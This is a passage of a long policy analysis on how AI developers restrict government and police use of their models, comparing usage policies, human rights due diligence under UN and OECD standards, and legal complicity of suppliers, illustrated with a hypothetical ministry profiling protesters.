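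Other large developers have set narrower or looser limits. In May 2024 Microsoft barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition, and barred police anywhere from using it to identify people live through body-worn or dashboard cameras. These rules gave people in the United States more protection than people elsewhere. Meta's policy for its open Llama models prohibited military uses and espionage, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. The Llama policy deferred to the law on personal data. xAI's policy of January 2025 told users to obey the law and respect people's privacy, but had no separate rules on policing, biometrics or censorship, so in practice it came close to allowing any lawful use.

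### How Anthropic grants exceptions

Anthropic's usage policy applies to a government agency unless a contract changes it. Anthropic's terms for federal customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft, for example, allow use only in compliance with that policy. Anthropic alone decides whether to grant an exception, which must be tailored to the agency's "public mission and legal authorities". It bases the decision on whether it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses.

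A help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, lists what the company considers:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
- what the agency has legal authority to do
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has

In the page's one example, selected agencies may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Anthropic still bans their use of it for disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. In December 2025, the page limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's system for grading how dangerous its models are. Anthropic had placed its strongest models one level higher since May of that year.

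The public therefore knows roughly how Anthropic decides on exceptions but very little about the decisions themselves. Neither the policy nor the help page names the agencies with exceptions, gives their terms, or lists the requests Anthropic turned down. The help page lists the uses that stay forbidden, but the company can edit that page at any time. The policy itself does not rule out an exception for any use.

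The Pentagon dispute gave outsiders a rare look at the result. In its lawsuit, as Wittes quotes it, Anthropic described its policy as ruling out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and "surveillance of Americans en masse". The policy now in force contains neither phrase and bans much more. It bars customers from using Claude to help design any weapon, for "battlefield management", or to track anyone of any nationality without consent. Yet by Anthropic's own account, national security agencies were using Claude for operational planning in early 2026. The two red lines were probably what remained after Anthropic tailored its policy for the government. Someone who had read only the public policy would have badly overestimated what Anthropic was refusing to do for the Pentagon.

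### Refusing the customer

So far these limits concern uses. Anthropic states that its policy does not categorically prohibit any industry or line of business, so a police force may use Claude to draft its budget. This lets the public keep the benefit of harmless uses. But a developer has to know what a customer is doing to apply such a limit, and it often cannot see that. Refusing a customer altogether requires much less information.

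Wittes recommends this for ICE. No term in a Pentagon contract, Wittes argues, would stop immigration officers from using Claude to find and round up migrants. The answer is for Anthropic not to do business with ICE and not to supply Claude for immigration enforcement at all. (Wittes cites press reports that Anthropic has no contracts with the agency.)

For years, employees have pressed companies to refuse some customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes public objections by staff at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to their employers' work for the US military, police and ICE. EFF argues that people who build a tool deserve a say in whether governments misuse it. The 2026 dispute brought similar protests, though mostly about terms of use, and Townhall mentions almost 500 signatories from OpenAI and Google. According to EFF, early reports also showed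 people uninstalling ChatGPT at a much higher rate after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. Under this pressure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the original agreement was "opportunistic and sloppy" and published the added ban on surveillance, but OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer.

EFF made a more systematic proposal in 2011 for sales to repressive foreign governments and later adapted it to American agencies. The proposal borrows "know your customer" from export controls and anti-bribery law. Before and during a sale, a company would study what the agency says it wants, how the technology could be misused, which laws govern its use, and what journalists and human rights groups report about the agency. The company would have to withdraw if abuse was reasonably foreseeable. EFF lists warning signs, such as an agency that has already committed abuses with similar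 technology or one that refuses to let anyone audit its use. Outsiders would verify the process, and the company would publish its refusals where possible.

EFF's proposal would cover sales through resellers and integrators if the company knew or should have known that a government was the final buyer. Its application to frontier models is less clear. EFF exempts general-purpose technology unless the company has "a clear reason to believe" that customers will use it for surveillance. That would exempt a model sold to a health ministry but probably not one sold to a secret police force, and most sales fall somewhere between those cases. EFF's own examples are mainly systems that suppliers customize for surveillance. In a lawsuit EFF supports, for instance, Cisco is accused of helping China build tools to identify members of the Falun Gong religious movement. Frontier developers usually sell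 the same model to everyone, so there will often be no customization to show that they had reason to expect surveillance.

Anthropic already refuses some customers because of where they are or who owns them. Its usage policy prohibits giving anyone access in breach of its supported regions policy. In September 2025 the company extended the regional restrictions to businesses more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those businesses operate. It argued that governments in such regions can force companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Cornelißen reports that the 2026 update clarified which customers are excluded because of location and ownership.

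Rules like this are easy to apply, but they are a crude guide to who will misuse a model. They exclude a Chinese-owned furniture retailer in Berlin but not an abusive police force in a supported country. Anthropic has an agreement with Rwanda's government on AI for health and education, although Freedom House, which grades countries on political rights, rates Rwanda "not free". Refusing the whole government would deprive patients and pupils of real benefits. Judging each agency separately is probably better, and EFF takes this approach when it asks which part of government is making the purchase. Even then, the developer needs some assurance that the police will not end up using a health ministry's account.

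### What counts as mass surveillance?

Wittes supports Anthropic's lawsuit but thinks the company's red lines are badly drawn. "Mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. It seems to cover some plainly legal practices, such as using cameras to compare everyone who approaches the Pentagon with images of known terrorists, and some plainly illegal ones, such as intercepting Americans' messages in bulk without individual warrants. The Pentagon was not asking for the illegal kind, so Anthropic must have meant some lawful surveillance, but it had not specified which.

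Wittes considers tying the limit to statutes. Claude could then help with surveillance that Congress has authorised, like FISA's Section 702 programme, but not with collection under Executive Order 12333. But FISA mostly covers communications, and a covert database of medical records or DNA could be just as intrusive without involving any. Wittes instead proposes that Anthropic ban covert intelligence gathering that lacks a warrant or other legal process and aims to collect bulk data of any kind on large numbers of Americans. The ban would cover acquiring data but not analysing it.

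Limiting the ban to acquiring data makes the rule clear but permits too much. An agency that bought a city's location records could give them to Claude and ask who organises protests, and the ban would not apply because Claude had not acquired the data. Wittes argues that Anthropic should not regulate how the government handles data it obtained lawfully. But analysis is where a language model adds most to an agency's power, and a developer asked to supply it is deciding what it will itself contribute. Wittes reasonably worries that a ban on analysis could stop work on vaccination records. Anthropic's public policy handles that case by allowing aggregated and anonymised analysis and banning the tracking of a particular person.

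OpenAI's supporters have a different answer to vagueness. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that critics focused too much on the wording of the Pentagon deal, when what matters is that both sides share an understanding of what the models will and will not do. According to the post, both sides agree that domestic mass surveillance is ruled out, even when it relies on commercially available data. The argument has some merit, because parties who agree on the purpose of a rule can apply it to cases nobody foresaw. But the people who reached the understanding will eventually change jobs, leaving their successors with only the text.

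Vague rules can also become clearer with use. The Constitution bans "unreasonable" searches, and courts have spent two centuries working out what that means. OpenAI says its decisions on particular government projects will similarly build up a body of "case law". But courts publish their opinions, whereas OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company", so customers and the public may never learn how it has interpreted its own rules.

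Limits on autonomous weapons have the same problem. Wittes points out that there is no agreed international definition of such weapons. He suspects that this part of the dispute was largely hypothetical, because the US military does not currently use weapons that are autonomous in Amodei's sense. A developer would still need to settle the harder cases in advance. For example, a system that shoots down drones without human approval targets only machines, but the falling debris can kill people.

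### Who is left out

In the Pentagon dispute, both companies' red lines on surveillance protect Americans but not most of the world's people, though a model can profile a protester in Nairobi as easily as one in Chicago.

One defence is that a person's own government is usually the most dangerous to them, since it can arrest them, take away their job, or rig the election that might have removed it. OpenAI's principles are based on this idea. Under them, domestic surveillance is objectionable because it damages the relationship between a government and the people under its jurisdiction, while foreign intelligence collection is acceptable within appropriate limits. Because the principles cover any government's surveillance of its own population, they would give the protester in Nairobi some protection from the Kenyan police, but not from the National Security Agency.

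This is a good reason to give people extra protection at home. It is a much weaker reason to give foreigners none, because governments can kill people abroad, refuse them visas, and share files with the police forces that can arrest them. A developer could allow intelligence work on particular foreign targets while forbidding customers to compile lists of people abroad based on their politics. Anthropic's published exception for foreign intelligence requires only compliance with the law. Its public policy already has better wording, which protects anyone from tracking. The company narrows that protection when it negotiates with a government, and the people who lose it have no part in the negotiation.

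### Rules from companies nobody elected

OpenAI raises the democratic objection against itself, saying it is "not elected" and "not a government oversight body". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that firms should help inform decisions about government AI, "not make them alone". Yet the company's November policy puts it in charge of approving police and intelligence uses, which means it is making public decisions even if it doesn't want to.

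Recent rule changes show how much power developers have when they set these limits. Until November, Anthropic barred customers from targeting voters with personalized messages based on their individual profiles. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the company dropped this rule in its new policy but still bans deceiving voters. OpenAI continues to prohibit political campaigning. The two companies have set opposite rules on a question about how elections should work, and no legislature voted on either.

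The printer's argument answers part of this objection. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can go to Anthropic, and a government can buy from a rival or build its own model. A usage policy binds only the people who use the product. Federal agencies do feel the effect, and KnowTechie's *Anthropic says no to AI surveillance in Trump’s America* relays a Semafor report that Anthropic's limits annoyed law enforcement officials. But an agency annoyed at having to find another supplier can still act. The objection becomes serious if every capable supplier adopts the same limit, or if an agency cannot switch in time.

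A developer can also help public bodies do the oversight that it says should not be its own job. OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also wants to give oversight bodies their own AI tools, arguing that small teams using "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed. This would be valuable, but it would make the overseers depend on the companies that supply the agencies they oversee.

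The democratic objection is strongest against private exceptions. A published ban lets voters and legislators see what a company has refused, argue about it, and pass a law if they disagree. When a company and an agency agree on an exception in private, the public and most legislators cannot tell which rule applies. A developer that took the objection seriously would publish the substance of each exception, name the agency where secrecy law allowed, and set an end date for any limit it defends as temporary.

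### Two policies applied to the ministry

If the interior ministry's reseller had supplied Claude under the standard policy, the protest list would have broken that policy in several ways. The analysts used stored data to track people's locations, posts and associations without consent. They also used the model to rank likely organisers for the police, which amounts to suggesting whom to investigate or detain. The policy would apply even though the ministry's own law let it collect the phone records and it bought through a reseller. It would also apply if a chain of automated agents did the work. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists, among its first examples of forbidden surveillance, agents that monitor people's movements or online activity without notice or consent.

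The ministry could still use Claude to translate documents or to estimate the size of a crowd from anonymized data. It could also ask for a tailored exception. Its legal authority would help its request, but its weak independent oversight would hurt it, since no judge approves its collection of phone records. Even with an exception, the ban on domestic surveillance would still apply, as it does to every agency according to Anthropic's help page.

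If the reseller had supplied an OpenAI model instead, the ministry's first breach of OpenAI's policy would have been using the model for law enforcement without approval. This would have been a breach even if the analysts had used the model only to summarise burglary reports. The reseller may also have needed approval to offer direct access to the model.

Suppose the ministry had applied honestly. The ban on crime prediction might not apply, because the analysts relied on people's movements and posts as well as their traits. The ministry could also argue that a statute authorised its surveillance and that police officers made the final decision to detain. But OpenAI refuses to support retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, which would cover detaining the organisers of a peaceful march. The ministry would presumably answer that it was looking for people who had planned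 violence. OpenAI's reviewers would then have to decide whether to believe it, and their best evidence would be the press reports of earlier arrests.

Anthropic's standard policy gives the clearer answer, since no official has to judge the ministry's motives. OpenAI's policy has the advantage of requiring someone to review the ministry before it starts police work, but only if the ministry admits what it is doing. An order for "document analysis" might never reach a reviewer. Under either policy, the passers-by whom the police detained would have no claim of their own, because a usage policy is an agreement between a company and its customers.

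## The case for human rights due diligence

Human rights due diligence starts with people like those passers-by, who have no contract with anyone. A company asks whom its business could hurt, tries to prevent the harm, checks whether its efforts are working, and reports what it has done. The passers-by have rights that don't depend on the developer's policy or on how the ministry interprets its own law. On this view, a company involved in violating those rights has a responsibility to them even if it didn't break a promise or a law.

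The main source for the approach is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, drafted the principles for the UN, and its Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. They create no new obligations in international law, but they have become the usual reference point for what companies owe. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, aligns its own standards for multinational companies with them.

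### Why national law is not enough

The principles give states a duty to protect people from abuse and give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights. The company's responsibility applies whether or not the state can or will fulfill its duty, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. This contradicts the any-lawful-use view, under which the supplier need not consider a use further once the client's lawyers have approved it.

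Companies have to respect, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948, the two UN covenants of 1966 and the core labour standards. The treaty relevant to the interior ministry is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It forbids arbitrary detention and arbitrary interference with privacy, and it lets governments restrict peaceful assembly only when the law allows it and a purpose such as public safety requires it. Even if national law allowed the ministry to rank everyone who marched, it would have to show that it needed to rank them all, which would be hard if most of them had marched peacefully. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2020 that people's privacy can be violated even at an assembly in a public place.

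International human rights standards give a developer a partial answer to the complaint that nobody elected it. Governments wrote these standards, and most have accepted them. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, and Uganda joined it in 1995. In a 1994 case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee decided that laws against sex between men violate the Covenant. A developer that refused to help Ugandan police find gay men could therefore point to a treaty that binds Uganda. The answer is only partial because someone has to apply the treaty to new facts. The Covenant's term "necessary" leaves about as much room for argument as "unreasonable" does in the US Constitution, and the developer would often have to interpret it without a court's help.

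A company can usually respect both local law and human rights. A law that permits the ministry to profile protesters does not oblige a foreign company to help. Conflicts arise when a government can compel a company to act, for example by ordering it to hand over records. The company should then honour the rights as far as it can and be able to show that it tried. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) advises companies to state their commitment to human rights openly and negotiate over it before deployment. It also advises them to avoid letting governments use their AI to repress peaceful protest, and to consider leaving, or never entering, places where they cannot respect human rights.

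### Three relations to a harm

What a company has to do depends on how it is involved. The principles distinguish three relations.

| Relation | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own conduct produces the harm | Stop or prevent it, and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | The company's conduct combines with someone else's to produce the harm, or helps or encourages another party to do it | Stop its own part, use its influence to reduce the rest, and share in the remedy |
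| Directly linked | Another party does the harm, and a business relationship connects it to the company's products, services or operations | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm; it need not provide a remedy itself |

The OECD uses invented companies to illustrate causing harm and being directly linked to it. One company trains a model on its users' private data without properly telling them and lets the data leak into the model's answers, so it causes a violation of their privacy. Another, building a skin cancer detection tool, buys labelled images from a contractor whose workers suffer from looking at graphic pictures all day, so it is directly linked to their distress. Under the United Nations commentary, business relationships explicitly include those with state bodies, so a developer can be directly linked to what a ministry does with its model.

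Contribution is the hard case, and the UN text never defines it. Under the OECD's definition, a contribution has to be substantial, which rules out minor or trivial involvement. In the OECD's example, a firm sells a system that monitors employees through cameras, emails and laptops and can flag those who complain about the company. The buyer, already reported to have been fined for union busting, uses it to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. The OECD counts the seller as a contributor because the product's intended use was likely to cause harm, the safeguards were too weak, and the buyer's record made harm more likely. In a second version, a university gets the same system for a study of productivity and secretly uses it on its own staff. The OECD does not count the seller as a contributor in that case, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave much cause for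 concern.

A frontier model sold to an interior ministry falls between the two versions. Nobody designed the model to find protest organisers, and its maker may have trained it to refuse some requests to do so. But a ministry with a record of arresting protesters looks much more like the union-busting employer than the university.

Ruggie later described contribution and direct linkage as a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its precautions were. A company's place can therefore change even if its product doesn't. The OECD says that if the cancer-detection firm keeps buying labels and does nothing for the workers, it may eventually become a contributor. Under the UN commentary, a company's activities include its omissions, so a company that ignores a harm can still move from direct linkage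 to contribution.

The UN human rights office gave an example closer to the ministry's case in its 2012 guide to the principles. A company contributes to harm if it gives a government data about internet users and the government uses the data to trace and prosecute dissidents. A developer that supplies a model is less directly involved, because the ministry brings its own data, but the model may do more to single people out than the company's data did.

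### Severity and leverage

A developer with thousands of business customers cannot investigate all of them. The principles let a company start with the most severe harms, judged by their scale (how grave they are), scope (how many people they affect) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore victims to their earlier position). A company should also act first where delay would make a harm impossible to remedy. The OECD adds likelihood, so a company also weighs a very grave but improbable harm against a milder one that happens every day.

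The harm from the ministry's list is severe in scale, scope and irremediability. One of the OECD's examples of grave scale is an AI system that tracks a target group's movements and daily habits so that someone can act against them. The scope extends beyond the people arrested, because the analysts profiled everyone they could match to a phone, and some people will stay at home next time. The harm can't be fully remedied, because money can replace lost wages but can't undo a month in a cell, and once the police have copied the list, nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

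Leverage is a company's ability to change another party's harmful conduct. A frontier developer's leverage depends largely on how its model is supplied, because that determines who can cut off access. The OECD suggests that companies keep some leverage after a sale through the services a system needs to run, such as servers, updates and customer support. That suggestion conflicts with the White House's June memorandum, which directs American national security agencies not to give suppliers that kind of leverage. With those agencies, a developer therefore has to use most of its leverage before it signs a contract.

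A company with too little leverage should try to build more, for instance by working with other companies. This could be effective in a market with so few suppliers. The OECD describes foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, as possible "control points", places in a supply chain where a few firms deal with many others. If the main developers all required their resellers to check police customers, a ministry would struggle to avoid the checks. But such coordination would also strengthen the democratic objection to rules made by companies, and competition law may restrict it. The OECD thinks credible efforts of this kind usually comply with competition law, but advises companies to be open about them and to consult the authorities when in doubt.

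If a company can neither prevent the harm nor gain the leverage to do so, it should consider ending the relationship. The OECD treats this as a last resort, though a severe enough harm can justify leaving without further attempts at persuasion. The company first has to ask whether leaving would hurt people, as it might if a hospital network depended on the same contract. It may also take longer to leave a relationship that is "crucial" to its business. But the UN commentary's example of a crucial relationship is one that provides an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. A government client mostly provides money, so a developer would find it hard to justify staying with an abusive ministry on this ground, however large the contract.

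If it stays anyway, it should be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm, and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

### The ministry, from the order form to the remedy

Due diligence on the ministry should have begun before the sale. The developer could have given its resellers a short list of buyers to refer back to it, and any such list should include an interior ministry that directs the police. The OECD recommends a system like this for flagging high-risk sales, along with training sales staff, putting human rights terms in contracts with sales partners, and tying sales teams' incentives to these policies. In the example, the developer received the ministry's name in the reseller's sales reports, but nobody acted on it.

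The developer then has to find out what the ministry is likely to do with the model. "Document analysis" could mean almost anything, so it should ask which departments will use the model and on what records. It should also read the country's surveillance law and press reports of earlier arrests. Normally it should consult the people its product may harm. It cannot identify the people who will march next year, but the principles allow it to consult others instead, such as independent experts and human rights defenders. A few conversations with local lawyers would probably have been enough to show a serious risk.

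The developer could have refused the sale at that point. It could also have supplied only the parts of the ministry that do no policing, such as a passport office, provided it could keep the accounts separate. Or it could have sold to the police on conditions: a written list of permitted tasks, a right to suspend access, and regular review of prompts by the cloud provider, which would report serious breaches. Given the law and the record of arrests, supplying only the passport office looks like the best choice. Enforcing the conditions would depend on a provider that earns money from the account, and the analysts in the example knew how to split their work into innocent-looking steps.

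If the developer had sold to the police anyway, rising social tensions would have been a reason to reassess the relationship, according to the UN commentary. The demonstrations had gone on for a month before the analysts loaded the phone records, so the developer would have had time to ask the provider for a closer review or to suspend the account until the protests ended.

When the newspaper publishes the list, people are already in cells, and the harm is severe enough that the developer should act within hours. It should ask the provider to suspend the ministry's access. It should also ask the provider to preserve the prompts, which the provider would otherwise keep for only 30 days, because they may be the best evidence of how the police chose whom to detain. The prompts contain the names and movements of everyone on the list, so the provider should store them securely and release them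 only to a court or an independent investigator.

The developer can then use the suspended account as leverage, for example by offering to restore access for harmless work if the ministry deletes the list, reviews every detention that relied on it, and accepts an outside audit. If the ministry refuses, the developer should check whether any other service depends on the model and then end the relationship. It should track the results by comparing the ministry's assurances with what the detainees' lawyers report. Finally, it should publish an account of what happened and what it changed, leaving out anything that could expose the detainees further.

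The developer cannot free detainees, but it can state in writing how often its model matches posts to the wrong phones, which a defence lawyer could show to a judge. It can also apologise and help pay for lost earnings and legal or medical costs. The OECD also counts changes to the company's procedures as part of a remedy, since they can prevent the harm from recurring. To learn who needs help, the developer should have a complaints channel open to people who aren't its customers. People who don't know that a model helped select them are unlikely to use it, so the developer should also press the ministry to tell them.

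### Customised models and ignored warnings

How much of that remedy the developer owes depends on whether it contributed.

| What happened | Most likely relation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Original example: standard model, no checks | Open to dispute, with contribution somewhat more likely | A modest share, if it contributed |
| The developer screened the ministry, arranged reviews and suspended access quickly | Directly linked | None required, but it should press the ministry to provide one |
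| The developer trained the model to match posts to phones | Contributing | A large share |
| The developer ignored a credible warning | Contributing, at least from the time of the warning | A share for people detained afterwards |
| The developer's own staff compiled the list | Causing the violation of privacy and contributing to the detentions | For both |

In the original example, the developer clearly failed at due diligence, but that alone does not make it a contributor. It sold a general product, forbade this use and did not know about it, which all count in its favour. However, the model did much of the work of singling people out, the ministry's record was public, and the missing safeguard, a review of prompts the provider already held, would have been fairly cheap. Ruggie's factors therefore point toward contribution. Someone who relied on the OECD's example might disagree, because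 tracking protesters was not the model's intended use.

Customisation removes most of that doubt. Suppose the ministry had complained that the model often matched posts to the wrong phones, and the developer had trained a special version that made fewer of these errors. The developer would then have known what the ministry was using the model for and helped it do so more effectively, and the harmful use would have become the intended one. Better accuracy would have spared some of the passers-by, but it would also have helped the police find the organisers.

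Milder changes are harder to judge. A police force might need a model that refuses less, for example one that will discuss violent crime, just as a public health agency did when Anthropic adapted Claude for it. Loosening the refusals helps with ordinary case files but may also make abuse easier, so a fair assessment would look at what safeguards the developer added in their place. A developer that removed refusals without adding any review of prompts would be closer to contributing to abuse than one that sold the standard version.

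A warning changes what the developer knows. A general email about the government's repression would add little to the press reports, but a letter from a local human rights group with the names of three detainees, dates and a page of the ranked list would call for action within days. If the developer investigated, suspended the account in the meantime and then received a convincing explanation, it would have a good case that it remained only directly linked to the harm. If it forwarded the letter to the sales department and renewed the contract, it would have little defence against the charge of contributing to the harm. Some of the same facts matter in the law on complicity, which has its own tests for knowledge and assistance.

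### What the UN and OECD say about state customers

The principles apply to states as well as companies. States should oversee the firms they hire to provide public services that may affect human rights, and promote respect for human rights among all the businesses they buy from. A government that follows this advice would welcome a developer's questions. The advice is less useful when the government is the abuser, and most guidance on AI has the same limit.

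The UN human rights office has applied the principles to technology companies through its B-Tech project, which began publishing papers in 2020. According to the papers on "end-use", a company's due diligence includes harm from how its customers, whether businesses or states, use its products, so its responsibility continues after the sale. The project works closely with governments and companies and runs a forum where technology firms learn from one another, according to a 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council.

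*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, examines governments as buyers of AI. The group, a panel of independent experts, received reports that China uses face recognition to identify dissenters and ethnic minorities, and that AI has been used to identify human rights defenders in India and the Philippines. It also observes that people usually cannot stop dealing with public services the way they can with a business. Officials often know less than their suppliers about how the systems work, and have little time to question what the suppliers tell them. This supports the argument that a developer should tell its clients where its model fails.

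However, the Working Group deliberately left out the companies that develop AI, saying only that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life. It also focused on systems built for one task. Developers of general-purpose models can learn from its work what a responsible agency would do, but not when to refuse an irresponsible agency.

The UN human rights office's June 2026 report is also mainly about states. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office wants governments to hold off on using AI in policing, border control, welfare and military work where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. It also wants independent assessments and contractual safeguards when governments buy AI, and fewer legal barriers to justice, such as excessive trade secrecy claims. CADE's *OHCHR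 calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* mentions two other proposals, public registries of government AI systems and a right to contest decisions made with AI. Both would help the ministry's detainees. The office thinks developers should face due diligence requirements too, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

The OECD's guidance is the only one of these recent documents written specifically for AI companies. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, followed the drafting for two years and was disappointed. One of its main criticisms is that the text does not explicitly name governments as users of AI and as potential "mis-users" in repressive regimes. This criticism is largely fair. The OECD does list law enforcement and intelligence agencies among the types of user that affect risk, and it warns about "public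 and private malign actors". But its worked example of surveillance involves a private employer, and some of its advice assumes that the government wants to help. For example, it says a company whose customer is doing harm should encourage that country's authorities to inspect the customer and enforce the law, which in the ministry's case would mean asking the interior ministry to police itself.

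The guidance has a similar gap on ending relationships. The OECD notes that a customer may find it impossible to leave a developer because only a handful of companies make general-purpose models. It doesn't address the problem for a developer deciding whether to drop a ministry, which is what happens to everyone else who depends on the ministry's systems. OECD Watch expects the OECD to publish online examples for particular risks and users, and one about a security ministry would be useful.

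### How much the standard can require

The most common objection to due diligence is that it is voluntary. Google and Microsoft have publicly committed to the UN principles, but a company that breaks such a commitment will often face only criticism. Under the OECD standards, each participating government runs a National Contact Point that hears complaints and offers mediation. In 2015 the British contact point criticised Gamma International, a spyware maker, for its weak human rights policies after a complaint about the surveillance of Bahraini activists. It could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, and it had no power to fine the company or order compensation.

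In a 2025 report on technology companies, the UN human rights office recommended that states require human rights due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The European Union has gone furthest toward a general rule. Its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their "chain of activities", and to act on what they find.

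However, the directive mostly doesn't cover what customers do with a product after the sale. A company's chain of activities includes its suppliers, but after production it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store the product for the company or on its behalf. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included the use of products, but governments and the European Parliament narrowed its scope during negotiations. If a hosted model counts as a "product" at all, a developer might therefore have to check how its reseller behaves, but not how the ministry uses the model.

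Amendments in early 2026 weakened the directive in other respects. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. Companies have until July 2029 to comply. The amendments also removed a common EU rule on when victims can sue and left the question to national law. They did not extend the chain of activities to a product's use.

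Victims may have one way around this limit. The directive covers a company's own operations, and a developer that hosts its model runs every analysis on computers it controls. A lawyer for the detainees could argue that ranking protesters was therefore part of the developer's operations, no matter who typed the request. This argument is untested. It would be weaker in the ministry's case, where the cloud provider ran the model, and would not work if an agency ran its own copy.

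Due diligence on how governments use AI models remains largely voluntary, even in Europe, so it is a weak protection against a company that does not care about human rights. It can still be useful with companies that do care, or whose customers, investors or employees do, because it gives critics specific questions to ask. Whether a company checked a particular ministry before selling to it is a much harder question to avoid than whether it respects human rights.

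The vagueness of "contribute" is a more awkward problem, because companies have an incentive to exploit it. A developer that describes itself as directly linked does not have to provide a remedy, and it is usually the first to classify its own conduct. Two honest assessors could also disagree about the original ministry example. But the distinction matters mainly for remedy. The developer should screen the ministry, set conditions, watch for misuse and use its leverage whether it is contributing or only linked. A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to accept an outside panel's decision about which relation applies.

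### Due diligence on secret work

Secrecy hinders nearly every step of due diligence. A company that supplies an intelligence agency cannot consult the people the agency watches or track what happens to them, and it can publish very little. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that governments use AI for defence and intelligence with little or no transparency, and it points out that recent laws allow this. Under the EU's AI Act, police and migration authorities do not have to list their high-risk systems in the public database, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI has exemptions for national security and defence.

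The UN principles contain no such exemption. They protect legitimate commercial confidentiality, and they let a company use independent experts where it cannot consult the people affected. For secret work, these experts could be lawyers or former judges with security clearances, whom the developer pays but cannot overrule. OpenAI already has cleared engineers working alongside the Pentagon, so this is practical in at least some cases. But an engineer who depends on good relations with the client is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

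If the client will not allow even that, the developer has to judge the agency instead of how it uses the model. It can ask what the law lets the agency do, who inspects it, and whether courts or legislators have caught it breaking the rules. Anthropic considers similar points when it grants exceptions to its usage policy. This approach will miss an agency with a good reputation that has just started to behave badly. It may also be unfair to agencies in countries with a freer press, because their past abuses are better known.

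An honest agency that keeps its operations secret from the public can usually still show a developer that someone independent sees its work, such as an inspector general, a court or a parliamentary committee with access to the files. That answers defenders of secret work who might say due diligence would keep good technology from agencies that need it, because honest and abusive agencies both refuse to describe their operations. If nobody outside the agency can look, the developer can't know whether it is contributing to abuse, and under the UN principles it remains responsible if it is.

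## The case for treating suppliers as accomplices

Under the UN principles, a company that contributed to abuse should help put it right, but nobody can make it do so. A passer-by who spent weeks in a cell because of the ministry's list could write to the developer and receive an apology, some money or no reply. This is why some people want suppliers to answer in court. They argue that a company that knowingly helps a state persecute people has taken part in the persecution, and that its duty to the victims should be enforceable.

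The supplier may be the only participant the detainees can reach through the courts. Suing the ministry is often hopeless, because judges at home may be afraid of it and foreign courts usually give states immunity. A court can order a company to pay compensation. It can also make the company hand over contracts, emails and logs before a trial, which may be the only way for the detainees to learn how the police chose them.

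A supplier can be complicit in the gravest wrongs even when the client's own law permits them. A government can pass a statute that allows it to torture members of a banned religion, but the torture still violates international law, and so does knowingly helping with it. A contract term that allows any lawful use would not protect the supplier.

### When help becomes complicity

Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a wrong, with the state of mind the law requires. International courts largely agree that the help must have a substantial effect on the wrong, but that it can take almost any form and the helper need not be present.

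The classic case of a supplier held complicit is the Zyklon B trial of 1946. Bruno Tesch's firm in Hamburg sold the SS large quantities of Zyklon B, a cyanide gas made for killing lice. A British military court convicted Tesch and his deputy because they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the sales. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Berzon and Christen, 2023), Judge Marsha Berzon surveyed the law on complicity and concluded from the Zyklon B case that selling a legal product can be a crime in some circumstances.

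Later tribunals applied the same reasoning to communications equipment. In 2013 the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, for helping rebels who committed atrocities. Besides weapons, Taylor had sent them satellite phones and radio operators. The judges held that the test is the help's "effect in fact", so even a harmless item like a phone can qualify. Help can qualify even if it also serves lawful purposes. Taylor had provided a guesthouse that the rebels used both for peace negotiations and for moving arms.

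Some of the cases Berzon cites involve picking out victims, which is what the ministry used its model for. A Nuremberg tribunal held that Waldemar Klingelhoefer, an officer in a Nazi killing unit, was an accessory to murder because he found and handed over lists of Communist officials. An army chaplain in Rwanda, Emmanuel Rukundo, identified Tutsi refugees to soldiers, who took them away and killed them. Both men chose the victims themselves, whereas a software company makes it easier for someone else to choose. Berzon thought this difference did not matter much if the software was essential to finding people.

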